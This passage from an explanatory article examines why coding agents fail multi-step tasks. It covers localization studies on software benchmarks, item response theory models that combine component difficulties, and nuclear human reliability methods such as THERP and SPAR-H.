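| Nemotron-3 120B | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, command line only | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

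Writing the change has the lowest success rate in every row. For the smallest model, finding the file is nearly as hard. The largest Nemotron almost always finds the file, so perfect localization would add little to its score.

The high rates for verification are misleading. An agent that writes a faulty change and then misses the fault has failed at both stages, but the count includes only the earlier failure. Better testing might have saved many of the runs in the "write the change" column.

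The weaker models' later rates may also be too flattering, because the problems on which they get that far are probably the easier ones.

Some failures to find a file had more to do with the agent's tools than with the difficulty of searching. Without a planning tool that kept a to-do list in view, the smallest model's median run lasted five turns, and 69% of its runs ended without an edit, compared with 28% with the tool. When Fan and colleagues took away Mistral's special tools for reading, searching and editing files and left it only the command line, its file-finding rate on the same bugs fell from 0.95 to 0.77. A third of those runs ended without an edit, compared with about 1% before.

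A success rate of 0.75 for writing the change does not prove that this stage contains a hard step, since thirty steps that each have a 0.99 chance of success would give almost the same result.

### Millions of lines and a dozen lines

Localization becomes a much bigger problem when a change affects many parts of a large program. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from proposals for new features in projects such as Python and Kubernetes. Localization in these tasks means working out which existing code the new feature affects, since there is no bug to find. The programs average 2.4 million lines, and the human programmers changed an average of 65 files per task.

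Claude Opus 5, in two different harnesses, did best of the 28 agents but completed only 14% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues attribute about a third of the analysable failures to localization and a little over a quarter to writing code. Nearly all the localization failures were incomplete searches, where the agent changed some of the right files and missed others. Most of the existing files that agents changed were ones the human programmers had also changed, but the agents changed only 37% to 65% of the files that the humans did. The researchers used the human version as their reference, so some of the missed files may reflect a different but workable design.

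With this many files, even a reliable search can fail. An agent with an independent 99% chance of finding each of 65 files would find them all only 52% of the time. Localization is then more like a long series of chances to slip than a single hard step, although the agents missed files far too often for these to count as small slips.

Peng and colleagues also gave three agents a list of files from the human solution and a specification of the functions to write. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code went from solving 14% of the tasks to 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode from 1% to 17%. Even the best agent still failed two thirds of the tasks. The relative gains are much larger than those in the SWE-bench Lite experiment, but the specification covered what to build as well as where, so the gains can't all be due to localization.

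Short programs are at the other extreme. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, October 2026) planted 610 single-line faults in 144 solutions to programming exercises. A typical program had about a dozen lines, and a typical fault was a plus sign in place of a minus. The agents had to name the faulty line but not repair it. Without running the program, Luna 6 found 98.2% of the faults, Qwen 3.8 found 98.8% and Sol 6.1 found 99.9%.

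Rewriting the programs more awkwardly, without changing what they did, lowered the scores only slightly, to between 96.7% and 99.9%. Renaming variables and adding useless code made almost no difference. Restructured loops and double negatives caused more errors, and most of the new ones came from marking a correct but doubly negated condition as the bug. For these scores, an answer counted as correct if it gave any line of a statement that a rewrite had split across several lines. When Daxerer and colleagues accepted only the exact line, Luna 6 fell to 89.4% on the rewritten programs and Qwen 3.8 to 96.4%.

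The agents had advantages they would lack in ordinary work: a precise description of what the program should do, the knowledge that it contained exactly one fault, and a program short enough to fit on a page. Current models can therefore easily recognize a wrong line under good conditions. Finding the bug is hard in real projects because there is a lot of code, the bug report is vague, and a change affects many places.

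### Do better localization tools fix more bugs?

A search tool could help even an agent that usually finds the right file, because searching takes so much of its effort. In *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), agents spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, looking for the fault before making their first edit.

SHERLOC searches for the bug on the agent's behalf, giving a language model up to 20 turns to view files, search the code, list folders and follow the links between modules. The model then reports the suspected location, the root cause, an idea for the fix and the likely effects on other code and tests. Its top choice was a correct file for 84% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, but the line ranges it reported covered only 39% of the lines that the accepted fixes changed.

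When Tamoyan and colleagues hid the file names mentioned in the bug reports, SHERLOC's file score on Verified fell only from 81% to 80%. So SHERLOC wasn't just copying names from the reports, but it could still have memorized where the fixes belonged, as some models do on SWE-bench.

Tamoyan and colleagues gave SHERLOC's reports to repair agents in ten combinations of five models and two harnesses. The share of bugs fixed rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. They also report a gain of 5.95 points, but they calculated it by choosing the better of two versions of SHERLOC for each combination after seeing the results, which a developer couldn't do in advance. The share rose or stayed the same in eight of the ten combinations.

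The token savings were more impressive, at 37% for finding the fault and 23% overall. Finding the fault can take half of an agent's effort while causing far fewer than half of its failures, so a faster search may save a lot of money without helping agents fix many more bugs.

Even the 4.4-point gain isn't due only to locating the bug, because the reports also explain the cause and suggest a fix. The quality of that explanation seems to matter. In one combination, the agent fixed 62% of the bugs without SHERLOC. With SHERLOC, it fixed 76% of the bugs whose reports a language model rated very highly, but less than 62% of those whose reports were rated low. SHERLOC probably writes better reports for easy bugs, so this comparison overstates the effect of quality. Still, a confident but wrong diagnosis could easily mislead an agent.

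### Finding the code and understanding it

Checking what agents believe about the code shows in more detail what goes wrong after they find the bug. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 400 runs by four models on SWE-bench Pro and used a language model to extract every checkable claim from the agents' written reasoning. An agent running on the same language model then searched the original code and documentation for evidence for or against each claim.

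The average run contained 191 such claims, and at least 9.6% of them were false, or about 18 per run. The agents were wrong least often about what the task required (5.5%), and more often about how the existing code behaved (13.5%) and whether a proposed mechanism would work (14.7%). In one run, the agent assumed the program already handled every email field in a numbered series, when it handled only the first two.

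Most false claims did no damage, and 97% of the successful runs also contained at least one. Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 incorrect changes to false claims, but only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs was linked to a defect in this way. These results fit poorly with the simplest small-slips model, in which any error is fatal. But they don't show that the harmful claims concerned especially hard questions, since an agent might get the same question right on its next attempt.

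To test the links, Wang and colleagues replayed the runs and corrected a harmful claim just before the agent submitted its work. The agent repaired the connected defect in 89% of cases. The correction also pointed the agent towards its mistake, so the missing fact alone may not explain the repairs. Correcting all the harmful claims rescued only 11.7% of the failed tasks. The rest often had other defects, so many of these failures had more than one cause.

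Localization can therefore fairly be called the bottleneck for small models that struggle to find the right file, and for changes that affect dozens of files in a very large program. It can also be the bottleneck for a capable model with unsuitable tools. But finding the file is not the bottleneck for strong agents repairing bugs like those in SWE-bench. They nearly always find it, and most of their failures happen while they are working out what the code does and how to change it. It is harder to tell whether they have trouble finding the right function or line, because many correct repairs are in places that the accepted fix never touched.

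## Estimating the difficulty of a task's components from test results

Fan and colleagues had a language model read failed runs to find the hardest stage of a bug fix. Exam designers face a similar problem when a question requires several skills, but they usually have only the marks. They use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The same models work on a table of agents' results on tasks.

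### One ability and one difficulty

The simplest of them, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

P(success) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The log odds that an agent succeeds at a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of success if its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% if its ability is 1 higher, and 88% if it is 2 higher. METR's curve has the same form, but uses the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task instead of an estimated difficulty.

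A computer fits the model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the actual passes and failures most probable. *CWE-bench* (2026) does this for 250 software security tasks, which each agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agent. On 66 of the tasks, it predicts that even the strongest agent will fail more often than not.

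A single difficulty per task can fit the results well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a Rasch model of agents and tasks assigned a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time, but it was tested on the same results it was fitted to. The researchers warn that the difficulty estimate may also reflect factors such as overly strict grading or an impossible task. Ability is also a mixture, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits into one part for the model and one for the scaffold.

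The Rasch model can't show what makes a task hard. Agents complete both the uniform and the concentrated 100-step task half the time, so the model gives the two tasks the same difficulty. It also assumes that all agents find the same tasks hardest, so it captures only the part of a task's frailty that all agents share. It can't represent the difference between an agent that finds bugs easily but repairs them badly and one with the opposite strengths.

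### Components that multiply

Whitely (1980), in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests*, gave each component of a question its own Rasch model and multiplied the results:

P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂) × …

Here θ₁ is a person's ability on the first component and b₁ is the question's difficulty on it. The formula is the product rule again, with each probability now calculated from ability and difficulty. For a bug fix, the components might be finding the fault and repairing it, each of which can take many steps.

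Whitely later published under the name Embretson. In *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, Embretson and Yang (2006) defend the multiplication by arguing that mental tasks proceed in stages, so being good at a later stage doesn't help someone who reaches it with the wrong information.

Compensatory models allow strength in one skill to make up for weakness in another. They add the abilities together before converting the total into a probability:

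log odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much each skill counts on this question, and d is its overall difficulty. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives an example that doesn't fit this form. To solve x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, a student has to understand both fractions and equations, and skill with equations can't make up for being unable to add fractions.

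Agents' tasks may be of either kind. An agent that is poor at finding a fault by reading code might find it by running tests instead, in which case its skill at testing compensates. But if a task can be done in only one way, the product form is more plausible.

Fischer's linear logistic test model (1973) adds up difficulties instead of abilities. There is one ability, as in the Rasch model, and the difficulty of a question is the sum of the difficulties of the operations it requires:

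b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c

where q₁ is how many times the question requires operation 1, η₁ is that operation's difficulty and c is a constant. An operation with a difficulty of 1 lowers the log odds by 1. This takes an agent from 98% to 95% on a task it finds easy, but from 50% to 27% on one that was already an even bet. Under the product rule, by contrast, a component with a 0.9 chance of success always removes a tenth of whatever chance was left. If tasks grow by adding equal operations, Fischer's model therefore predicts that success will fall slowly at first and then almost exponentially.

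### One task, three answers

Suppose a task has two components, and an agent has a 0.95 chance of success on the first and 0.50 on the second. Multiplying these gives an estimated success rate of 0.475 for the task. A pure weakest-link rule uses the success rate of the hardest component, which is 0.50. A simple compensatory rule averages the log odds, which are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the first component and 0 for the second. The average is 1.47, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.81.

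| Components | Product | Weakest link | Averaged log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Easy component raised to 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Hard component raised to 0.54 | 0.513 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Hard component raised to 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second and third rows each improve one component by four percentage points. Improving the hard component helps more under the product rule, and it is the only change that helps under the weakest-link rule. When the log odds are averaged, improving the easy component helps more. If that component became perfect, its log odds would be infinite and the averaging rule would predict certain success, even though the agent would still fail the other component half the time.

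The averaging rule produces this odd preference because it gives equal increases in log odds the same value on either component, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about ten times as large an increase as going from 0.50 to 0.54. Under the product rule, a small increase δ in the log odds of a component with success probability p multiplies the task's success rate by about 1 + (1 − p)δ. Since 1 − p is 0.50 for the hard component and 0.05 for the easy one, the same increase in log odds raises the task's success rate about ten times as much when it is made on the hard component.

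If both components must succeed, the true success rate is between 0.45 and 0.50, so the compensatory answer of 0.81 is impossible. The rate is 0.45 if the two failures never coincide, and 0.50 if the agent fails the easy component only when it would also have failed the hard one.

The weakest-link rule is a good approximation here because one component is much harder than the other. It fails badly when difficulty is spread out. It predicts a success rate of 0.99 instead of 0.50 for the uniform 100-step task. Even for the concentrated task, which has two equally hard steps, it predicts 0.71.

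### Skills an agent either has or lacks

The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy and-gate") also requires every component, but it treats each skill as something an agent either has or lacks. A table called a Q-matrix lists the skills each task requires. The model then needs only two numbers per task. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test, defines the slip parameter s as the chance of failing despite having every required skill, and the guess parameter g as the chance of succeeding despite lacking at least one.

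P(success) = 1 − s with all the required skills, and g without

Suppose a repair requires two skills, finding the fault and editing the code, with s = 0.10 and g = 0.05. An agent with both skills succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent lacking one or both succeeds 5% of the time. A coding agent might "guess" by remembering where the published fix belongs without being able to find the fault.

A "slip" here is a failure of the whole task, so the slip parameter combines all the small errors an agent might make. If s and g are both small, repeated runs of the same task will mostly have the same outcome, much as they do in METR's data. The model then resembles the mix-of-tasks view, with missing skills explaining why an agent keeps failing the same tasks.

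DINA makes the strong assumption that missing one skill is as bad as missing several. The physics study uses a looser version, G-DINA, in which each skill can help on its own as well as in combination with others. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the stricter DINA to AI benchmarks, on the grounds that multi-step mathematics problems commonly need several skills at once.

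### What it takes to separate the components

A success rate of 0.475 on one task could come from two components with success rates of 0.95 and 0.50, in either order, or from two components at about 0.69 each. Running the agent a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of the overall rate, but it wouldn't help distinguish between these possibilities.

One solution is to score the components separately. Embretson and Yang describe how Whitely did this with verbal analogies. People first answered ordinary analogy questions. Later they saw the same questions without the answer options and had to state the rule behind each analogy. In another task, they received the correct rule and had to pick the answer that fit it. Oracle localization applies the idea behind this last task to coding agents.

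Scores on the parts can also show whether the list of components is complete. Embretson and Yang estimate how often people solve the whole question after passing every part, and how often they solve it after failing at least one. But the first figure can be well below 100% even when the list is complete. In a simulation where success was exactly the product of two components, simulated people who had passed both parts solved the whole question only 64% of the time. They attempted the parts and the whole separately, so they could be lucky on one and unlucky on the other. The same would happen to an agent tested on subtasks in separate runs.

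Components can also be harder in combination than alone. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) found that robot skills that scored well in isolation stalled when the robot had to chain them. In the isolated tests, a grasping skill began with the object, arm and camera placed much as in a successful demonstration. In the full task, it had to start from wherever the previous skill had left them. Multiplying the isolated scores would have overestimated the success rate of the full task.

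Checkpoints within a full run avoid this by recording how far the agent got. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly hadn't reached the earlier state it needed to reuse later in the task, although at first it had seemed bad at the reuse itself.

It is also possible to work out component difficulties without any subtask scores, if different tasks combine the components differently. Suppose one task needs components A and B, another needs A and C, and a third needs B and C. An agent's success rates on them are 0.475, 0.76 and 0.40. If each component is equally hard wherever it appears, then multiplying the first two rates and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's success probability:

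p_A² = (0.475 × 0.76) / 0.40 = 0.9025

So p_A is 0.95, and dividing the first two rates by it gives 0.50 for B and 0.80 for C. Taking logarithms turns each task into a linear equation, and the method works with enough independent equations. It fails if two components always occur together. Every ordinary bug fix requires both finding the fault and repairing it, so if an agent's chances of doing each were the same on every bug fix, testing it on more of them wouldn't separate the two chances.

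Embretson and Yang's *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* extends the product model to tests in which different questions need different components, such as school mathematics exams.

### Results from human tests

Synonym questions seem to have two components, thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it fits. In a well-known application from 1995, Maris fitted the product model to data that Janssen and De Boeck had collected on these subtasks and on complete questions. The two components accounted well for people's answers. Generating a synonym was far more important to success than judging one, so this seemingly very simple task had a hard component.

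Embretson and Yang tested how well such estimates work by simulating 2,000 people answering 15 questions with two components each. When the components were scored, the estimated difficulties matched the true ones almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.998. A newer method that used only the scores for complete questions reached 0.983. Estimates of people's abilities lost more accuracy without component scores, as their correlation with the true abilities fell from about 0.93 with component and total scores to 0.82 with total scores alone.

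This doesn't contradict the argument that a single success rate can't be split into components. The method compared 2,000 people whose two abilities were unrelated, so some were good at the first component and bad at the second. The questions these people failed showed which component was hard. The data also came from the same model that the method assumed.

Researchers have usually needed outside knowledge to analyze real tests without subtask scores. In one study of visual puzzles, Embretson separated working memory from general mental control using earlier evidence that the number and complexity of a puzzle's rules determined the load on memory. Embretson also assumed that the control component was equally hard in every puzzle.

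AI models are a less favourable case than the simulated people because there are fewer of them, and those that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) notes that accurate estimates are harder to get for product models than for compensatory ones.

### Multiplying and adding are hard to tell apart

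Tamano and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which researchers generated answers from a product model and fitted a compensatory model to them. The compensatory model fitted almost as well as the product model, especially when the two skills were highly correlated. It erred mainly for people who were strong in one skill and weak in the other, substantially underestimating their stronger skill.

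Agents with uneven skills are therefore the most informative. Under the product rule, an agent with a 70% chance of success on each of two components should succeed 49% of the time, and so should an agent with chances of 98% and 50%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 70% for the first agent and 88% for the second. Testing only agents of the first kind could miss this difference, because a compensatory model with a higher task difficulty could also predict 49% for them.

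Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, let a neural network learn how skills combine instead of choosing between the two forms. They fitted the network to the answers that 3,811 language models gave to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, and constrained it so that more of a skill can never lower the predicted chance of success.

The researchers obtained their Q-matrix by having GPT-4o-mini list the skills each question required and then merging similar skills into 100 groups. Human annotators agreed with 84% of a sample of the assignments. With the matrix fixed, the estimated skills hardly changed when the researchers trained the network again, with an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. A rival model whose dimensions were not set in advance produced unrelated dimensions each time it was trained, with a correlation of at most 0.43 even after the best possible rotation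 to align them.

Even so, the free model predicted answers to new questions somewhat better. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model has found meaningful components. Neither do stable estimates, because a fixed but wrong Q-matrix would also produce them.

### A direct comparison on planning questions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Their comparison covered 27 combinations of model and prompting method, and used 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. The questions were of eight types, such as which actions are possible now, or whether a given fact could ever become true.

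The table shows three of their models. AIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. The last column converts each model's results on held-out answers into the typical probability (a geometric mean) it gave to what actually happened.

| Model of ability | AIC | Probability given to held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,245 | 0.70 |
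| Two abilities, added | 23,033 | 0.70 |
| Two abilities, multiplied | 20,978 | 0.72 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that planning requires working out both the immediate effects of actions and everything that could eventually be reached, and that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. The first ability improved with model size and written reasoning, but the second barely improved with either.

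The comparison was less fair to the compensatory form than it looks, because the version tested adds the two abilities with equal weight on every question. Each model's total is a single number, so this version is the one-ability model with extra parameters, and it predicts about as well. A proper compensatory model would let the weights vary between questions, as in the version Tamano and colleagues describe. The result is evidence for two multiplied abilities over one ability, but it does not show that the product form predicts better than a proper compensatory model.

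In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving Qwen3.5-27B one component, a verified list of everything that could be reached in each problem. On questions about whether a fact could ever become true, the list raised accuracy from 57% to 70%, while irrelevant text of similar length had no effect. But on the other two types of question that depended heavily on the second ability, accuracy went from 54% to 52% and from 7% to 10%. If the missing list had been the main obstacle there too, both should have risen a good deal. Either Qwen couldn't use the list on those questions, or they contain another hard component that a two-ability model doesn't separate.

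## How safety engineering assigns error probabilities to task steps

Item response models need many people, or many agents, to attempt the same tasks. Nuclear engineers have no such data for reactor accidents, because serious accidents are too rare. Instead, they estimate the chance of error at each step a person must take, then combine those chances into a failure rate for the whole task. This method is called human reliability analysis.

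The practice began with the assembly of nuclear weapons. At Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, Alan Swain and colleagues spent the 1960s collecting data on how often people made mistakes at work. Swain's *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* appeared in 1963. Reactor engineers later needed the same kind of data. They calculated the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and leaving out operators' mistakes would have made the result too low. A major US reactor safety study in 1975 therefore used Swain's technique, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Four years later, operators at Three Mile Island made an accident much worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water.

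Swain and Guttmann (1980) circulated a draft of the THERP manual for comment. The final version came out in 1983 as Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) is a shorter companion that works through one case from start to finish.

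### A reactor leak in nine errors

In this case, a reactor's cooling system has a small leak, and operators in the control room follow a written emergency procedure to cool the reactor down. The analyst visits the plant, has an operator talk through the procedure, breaks it into steps and lists what could go wrong at each. An operator might skip a step or do it wrong, for instance by misreading a gauge or reaching for the wrong switch.

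Bell and Swain list 27 possible errors in the control room. The engineers who modeled the plant then judged that 16 of them would not cause the cooldown to fail. They set aside two more, both involving the emergency cooling valves, for separate study because of Three Mile Island, which left nine. The sorting had little to do with how likely each error was. Forgetting to close some ventilation dampers had the same basic error rate as forgetting to start the cooldown, but only the second counted as a failure.

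The Handbook's tables give each error a nominal rate, which is its probability under ordinary conditions. An operator following a long procedure without checkboxes has a 0.01 chance of skipping any given step. The chance of misreading a number is 0.01 on a graph, 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.001 on a digital display. Most of these rates have an error factor of 3, which means the analyst expects the actual rate to fall between a third of the nominal rate and three times the nominal rate in about 90% of situations.

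Next, the analyst adjusts the rates for working conditions. An emergency puts experienced operators under moderately high stress, which doubles the error rate for a single well-defined action and multiplies it by five for work such as monitoring a changing gauge. Finally, the analyst accounts for a second operator, who may catch the mistake. For misreading the cooldown curve, stress raises the nominal rate of 0.01 to 0.05, and a second operator who misses slightly more than half of such errors lowers it to 0.026. For turning a switch the wrong way, Bell and Swain start from 0.001, the upper limit of the range, instead of the nominal 0.0001, to keep the example from being too simple.

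| Error | Nominal rate | Under stress | Missed by both operators | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget to monitor pressure and temperature | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 13% |
| Misread the pressure | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 19% |
| Misread the temperature | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 3% |
| Misread the cooldown curve | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 31% |
| Forget to start the cooldown | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 12% |
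| Forget to respond to the water tank level | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 12% |
| Misread the tank level | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 9% |
| Select the wrong valve switches | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Turn the valve switches the wrong way | 0.0001 (0.001 used) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1% |

The analyst puts these rates on an event tree, which forks at each step into success on the left and error on the right. By the product rule, the path with no errors has a probability of 0.918. For each failure path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the successful steps before the error by the probability of the error itself. The failure paths' probabilities add up to 0.082.

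Analysts account for recovery from errors last because they can skip it if the estimated failure rate is already acceptably low. Leaving it out can only make that estimate too high. In this case, an alarm sounds when the water tank runs low. An operator who has forgotten about the tank has a 0.95 chance of noticing the alarm, which raises the overall success rate to 0.927.

Two of the nine errors, the misread pressure and the misread curve, account for half of the predicted failures. Bell and Swain calculate that replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter and redrawing the graph to make it easier to read would together raise the success rate from 0.927 to 0.958. Changing the valve switches could raise it by at most about 0.002.

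This example shows how a few hard steps can account for most of a task's risk of failure, but it isn't evidence that they usually do, because the analyst chose the uneven error rates. The same accident also requires a junior operator to do three jobs elsewhere in the plant, in protective clothing. Each job has an error rate of 0.04, and there is a 0.01 chance that nobody orders the jobs. The predicted failure rate for this part is 12%, which is higher than for the control room, and the three jobs contribute equally to it.

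The rates are also least certain for the kinds of work that seem most likely to contain hard steps. Bell and Swain say that most of the rates are extrapolated from similar work outside nuclear plants, and that most concern people following rules. They had relatively little information about errors of interpretation and decision-making. For diagnosis, the Handbook offers a separate model in which the chance that a crew has misunderstood the situation depends on how long ago the first clear signs appeared.

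### When one error makes another more likely

Suppose an operator has to set two similar valves and has a 0.01 chance of getting each one wrong. If the two errors are independent, the operator will get both wrong in an average of one in 10,000 attempts. But someone who misunderstands the instruction will probably set both valves wrong, so the real rate may be far higher.

THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. If N is the second step's error rate taken alone, the chance of an error there after an error at the first step is

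P(second error | first error) = w + (1 − w)N

The weight w is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. In effect, the second step copies the outcome of the first with probability w and is otherwise independent. If the first step succeeds, the chance of an error at the second therefore falls to (1 − w)N.

With high dependence and an N of 0.01, the chance of a second error is 0.505 after a first error and 0.005 after a success. The operator gets both valves wrong with a probability of 0.01 × 0.505, or about 0.005, which is fifty times the probability if the errors were independent. The chance of at least one error is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.015, compared with 0.020 if the errors were independent.

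| Dependence | Chance of second error after a first | Both valves wrong | At least one wrong | Failure rate in the control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0006 | 0.0194 | 1.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.0015 | 0.0185 | 2.7% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.0051 | 0.0150 | 8.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 15.3% |

The structure of the task therefore determines whether dependence raises or lowers the risk of failure. If one valve is a backup for the other, the plant fails only when both are wrong, and complete dependence makes that a hundred times as likely. If the plant needs both valves, one error is enough to cause a failure, and complete dependence halves the risk because the two errors occur in the same attempts.

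A long chain of steps is like the second case, so the clustered errors seen in agents' runs need not make long tasks fail more often. If each step of the uniform 100-step task kept its average error rate but was highly dependent on the step before it, the success rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.71. The gain comes entirely from the lower risk of error after a success. Bell and Swain warn that dependence need not be equally strong after success and after failure. If an error makes the next one more likely but a success changes nothing, the success rate stays at 0.50, because the task has already failed at the first error.

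A second operator is like the backup valve, since an error does damage only if both people miss it. The last column of the table applies each level of dependence to the second operator in the leak example. Under complete dependence, the second operator catches nothing. Bell and Swain chose high dependence because the second operator would be on the telephone, guiding the junior one, and would mostly trust the colleague at the controls. They judged that the second operator would still catch about half the errors.

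That judgment affects the predicted failure rate more than any single entry in the table of error rates. Moving from high to moderate dependence cuts the rate by two thirds, whereas making the curve impossible to misread would cut it by less than a third. Yet analysts choose between the middle levels by rough judgment. They pick low if they think the situation is much closer to zero dependence than to complete dependence, high if they think it is much closer to complete dependence, and moderate if they can't say.

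### Faster methods and the weight of a diagnosis

THERP takes a lot of work, and later methods need fewer numbers. HEART, which Jeremy Williams introduced in Britain in the 1980s, starts with a nominal error rate for a general type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error rate = nominal rate × [(m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and a is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. For a shortage of time, m is 11. If a task has a nominal error rate of 0.003 and the analyst sets a at 0.4 for a shortage of time, the bracket equals 5 and the error rate becomes 0.015.

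SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator, divides human work into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis, which includes interpreting a situation and deciding what to do, has a nominal error rate of 0.01. Action has a nominal rate of 0.001, based on simple slips such as pressing the wrong button. Analysts then multiply both rates by factors for conditions such as stress, available time and complexity.

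For a job with one diagnosis and 20 actions, the chance of success is 0.99 × 0.999²⁰, or 0.970. The diagnosis is ten times as error-prone as any action, but the actions cause about two thirds of the failures because there are so many of them. If the diagnosis is highly complex, SPAR-H multiplies its error rate by five. The success rate then falls to 0.931, and the diagnosis causes nearly three quarters of the failures. With 50 actions instead of 20, the diagnosis and the actions would cause about equal shares of the failures.

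So a task can contain a step that is much harder than all the others and still fail mostly through small slips. Whether the hard step or the slips cause more failures depends on the number of easy steps as well as the difficulty of the hard one. The example also assumes that only the diagnosis is highly complex. If the actions were too, SPAR-H would multiply their error rates by five as well, and they would again cause most of the failures.

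This calculation goes somewhat beyond the normal use of SPAR-H. Analysts normally apply it to a whole event, such as a crew failing to isolate a leak, and give the event one diagnosis rate and one action rate, however many switches the crew has to turn. An analyst who counted the 20 actions as one event would get a failure rate of 1.1% instead of 3.0%. The result depends on how the analyst divides the task into steps, and the nominal rates don't determine that.

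### How well the estimates hold up

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed the available methods and found 72 potentially relevant tools and acronyms, 37 of which it excluded from further study.

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested three methods (THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker British technique) on tasks whose true error rates were known to the researchers but not to the analysts. Thirty analysts, ten for each method, each estimated error rates for 30 tasks. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, and 38% were within a factor of three. The estimates correlated significantly with the true rates for 23 of the 30 analysts, and no method was clearly better than the others.

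Most of the analysts could tell error-prone tasks from safe ones to some extent, which helps in deciding what to redesign. Their estimates are less useful for predicting the success rate of a long task. If an analyst puts the error rate at 0.001 per step and the true rate is 0.01, the analyst will predict that a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time, when it actually succeeds 37% of the time.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions with the behaviour of real crews. Fourteen crews from a working nuclear plant handled simulated accidents at the Halden reactor project in Norway. As Forester, Dang and colleagues describe in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, teams of analysts from several countries used different methods to predict the crews' performance without knowing the results. According to the US Nuclear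 Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate group of experts then compared the predictions with the results for nine actions after a steam generator tube ruptured and four after the supply of feedwater failed.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the study's results spanned close to three orders of magnitude, and that the depth of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience because the methods gave too little guidance.

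Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities, though. All fourteen would get an action right 87% of the time if its true failure rate were 0.01, and still 23% of the time if it were 0.1. The study was better suited to testing whether analysts could tell which actions would give crews trouble, and why.

It also couldn't cleanly separate flaws in a method from flaws in how analysts applied it, since most teams used different methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in the United States with nine teams, in which several of the methods were each given to two teams. Teams using the same method still reached different results, partly because they understood the scenario differently before they assigned any numbers. In a European exercise in the 1980s, teams had also disagreed at first about which errors to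 include, so nobody could compare their estimates directly. The estimates still varied considerably after the organisers gave everyone the same definitions.

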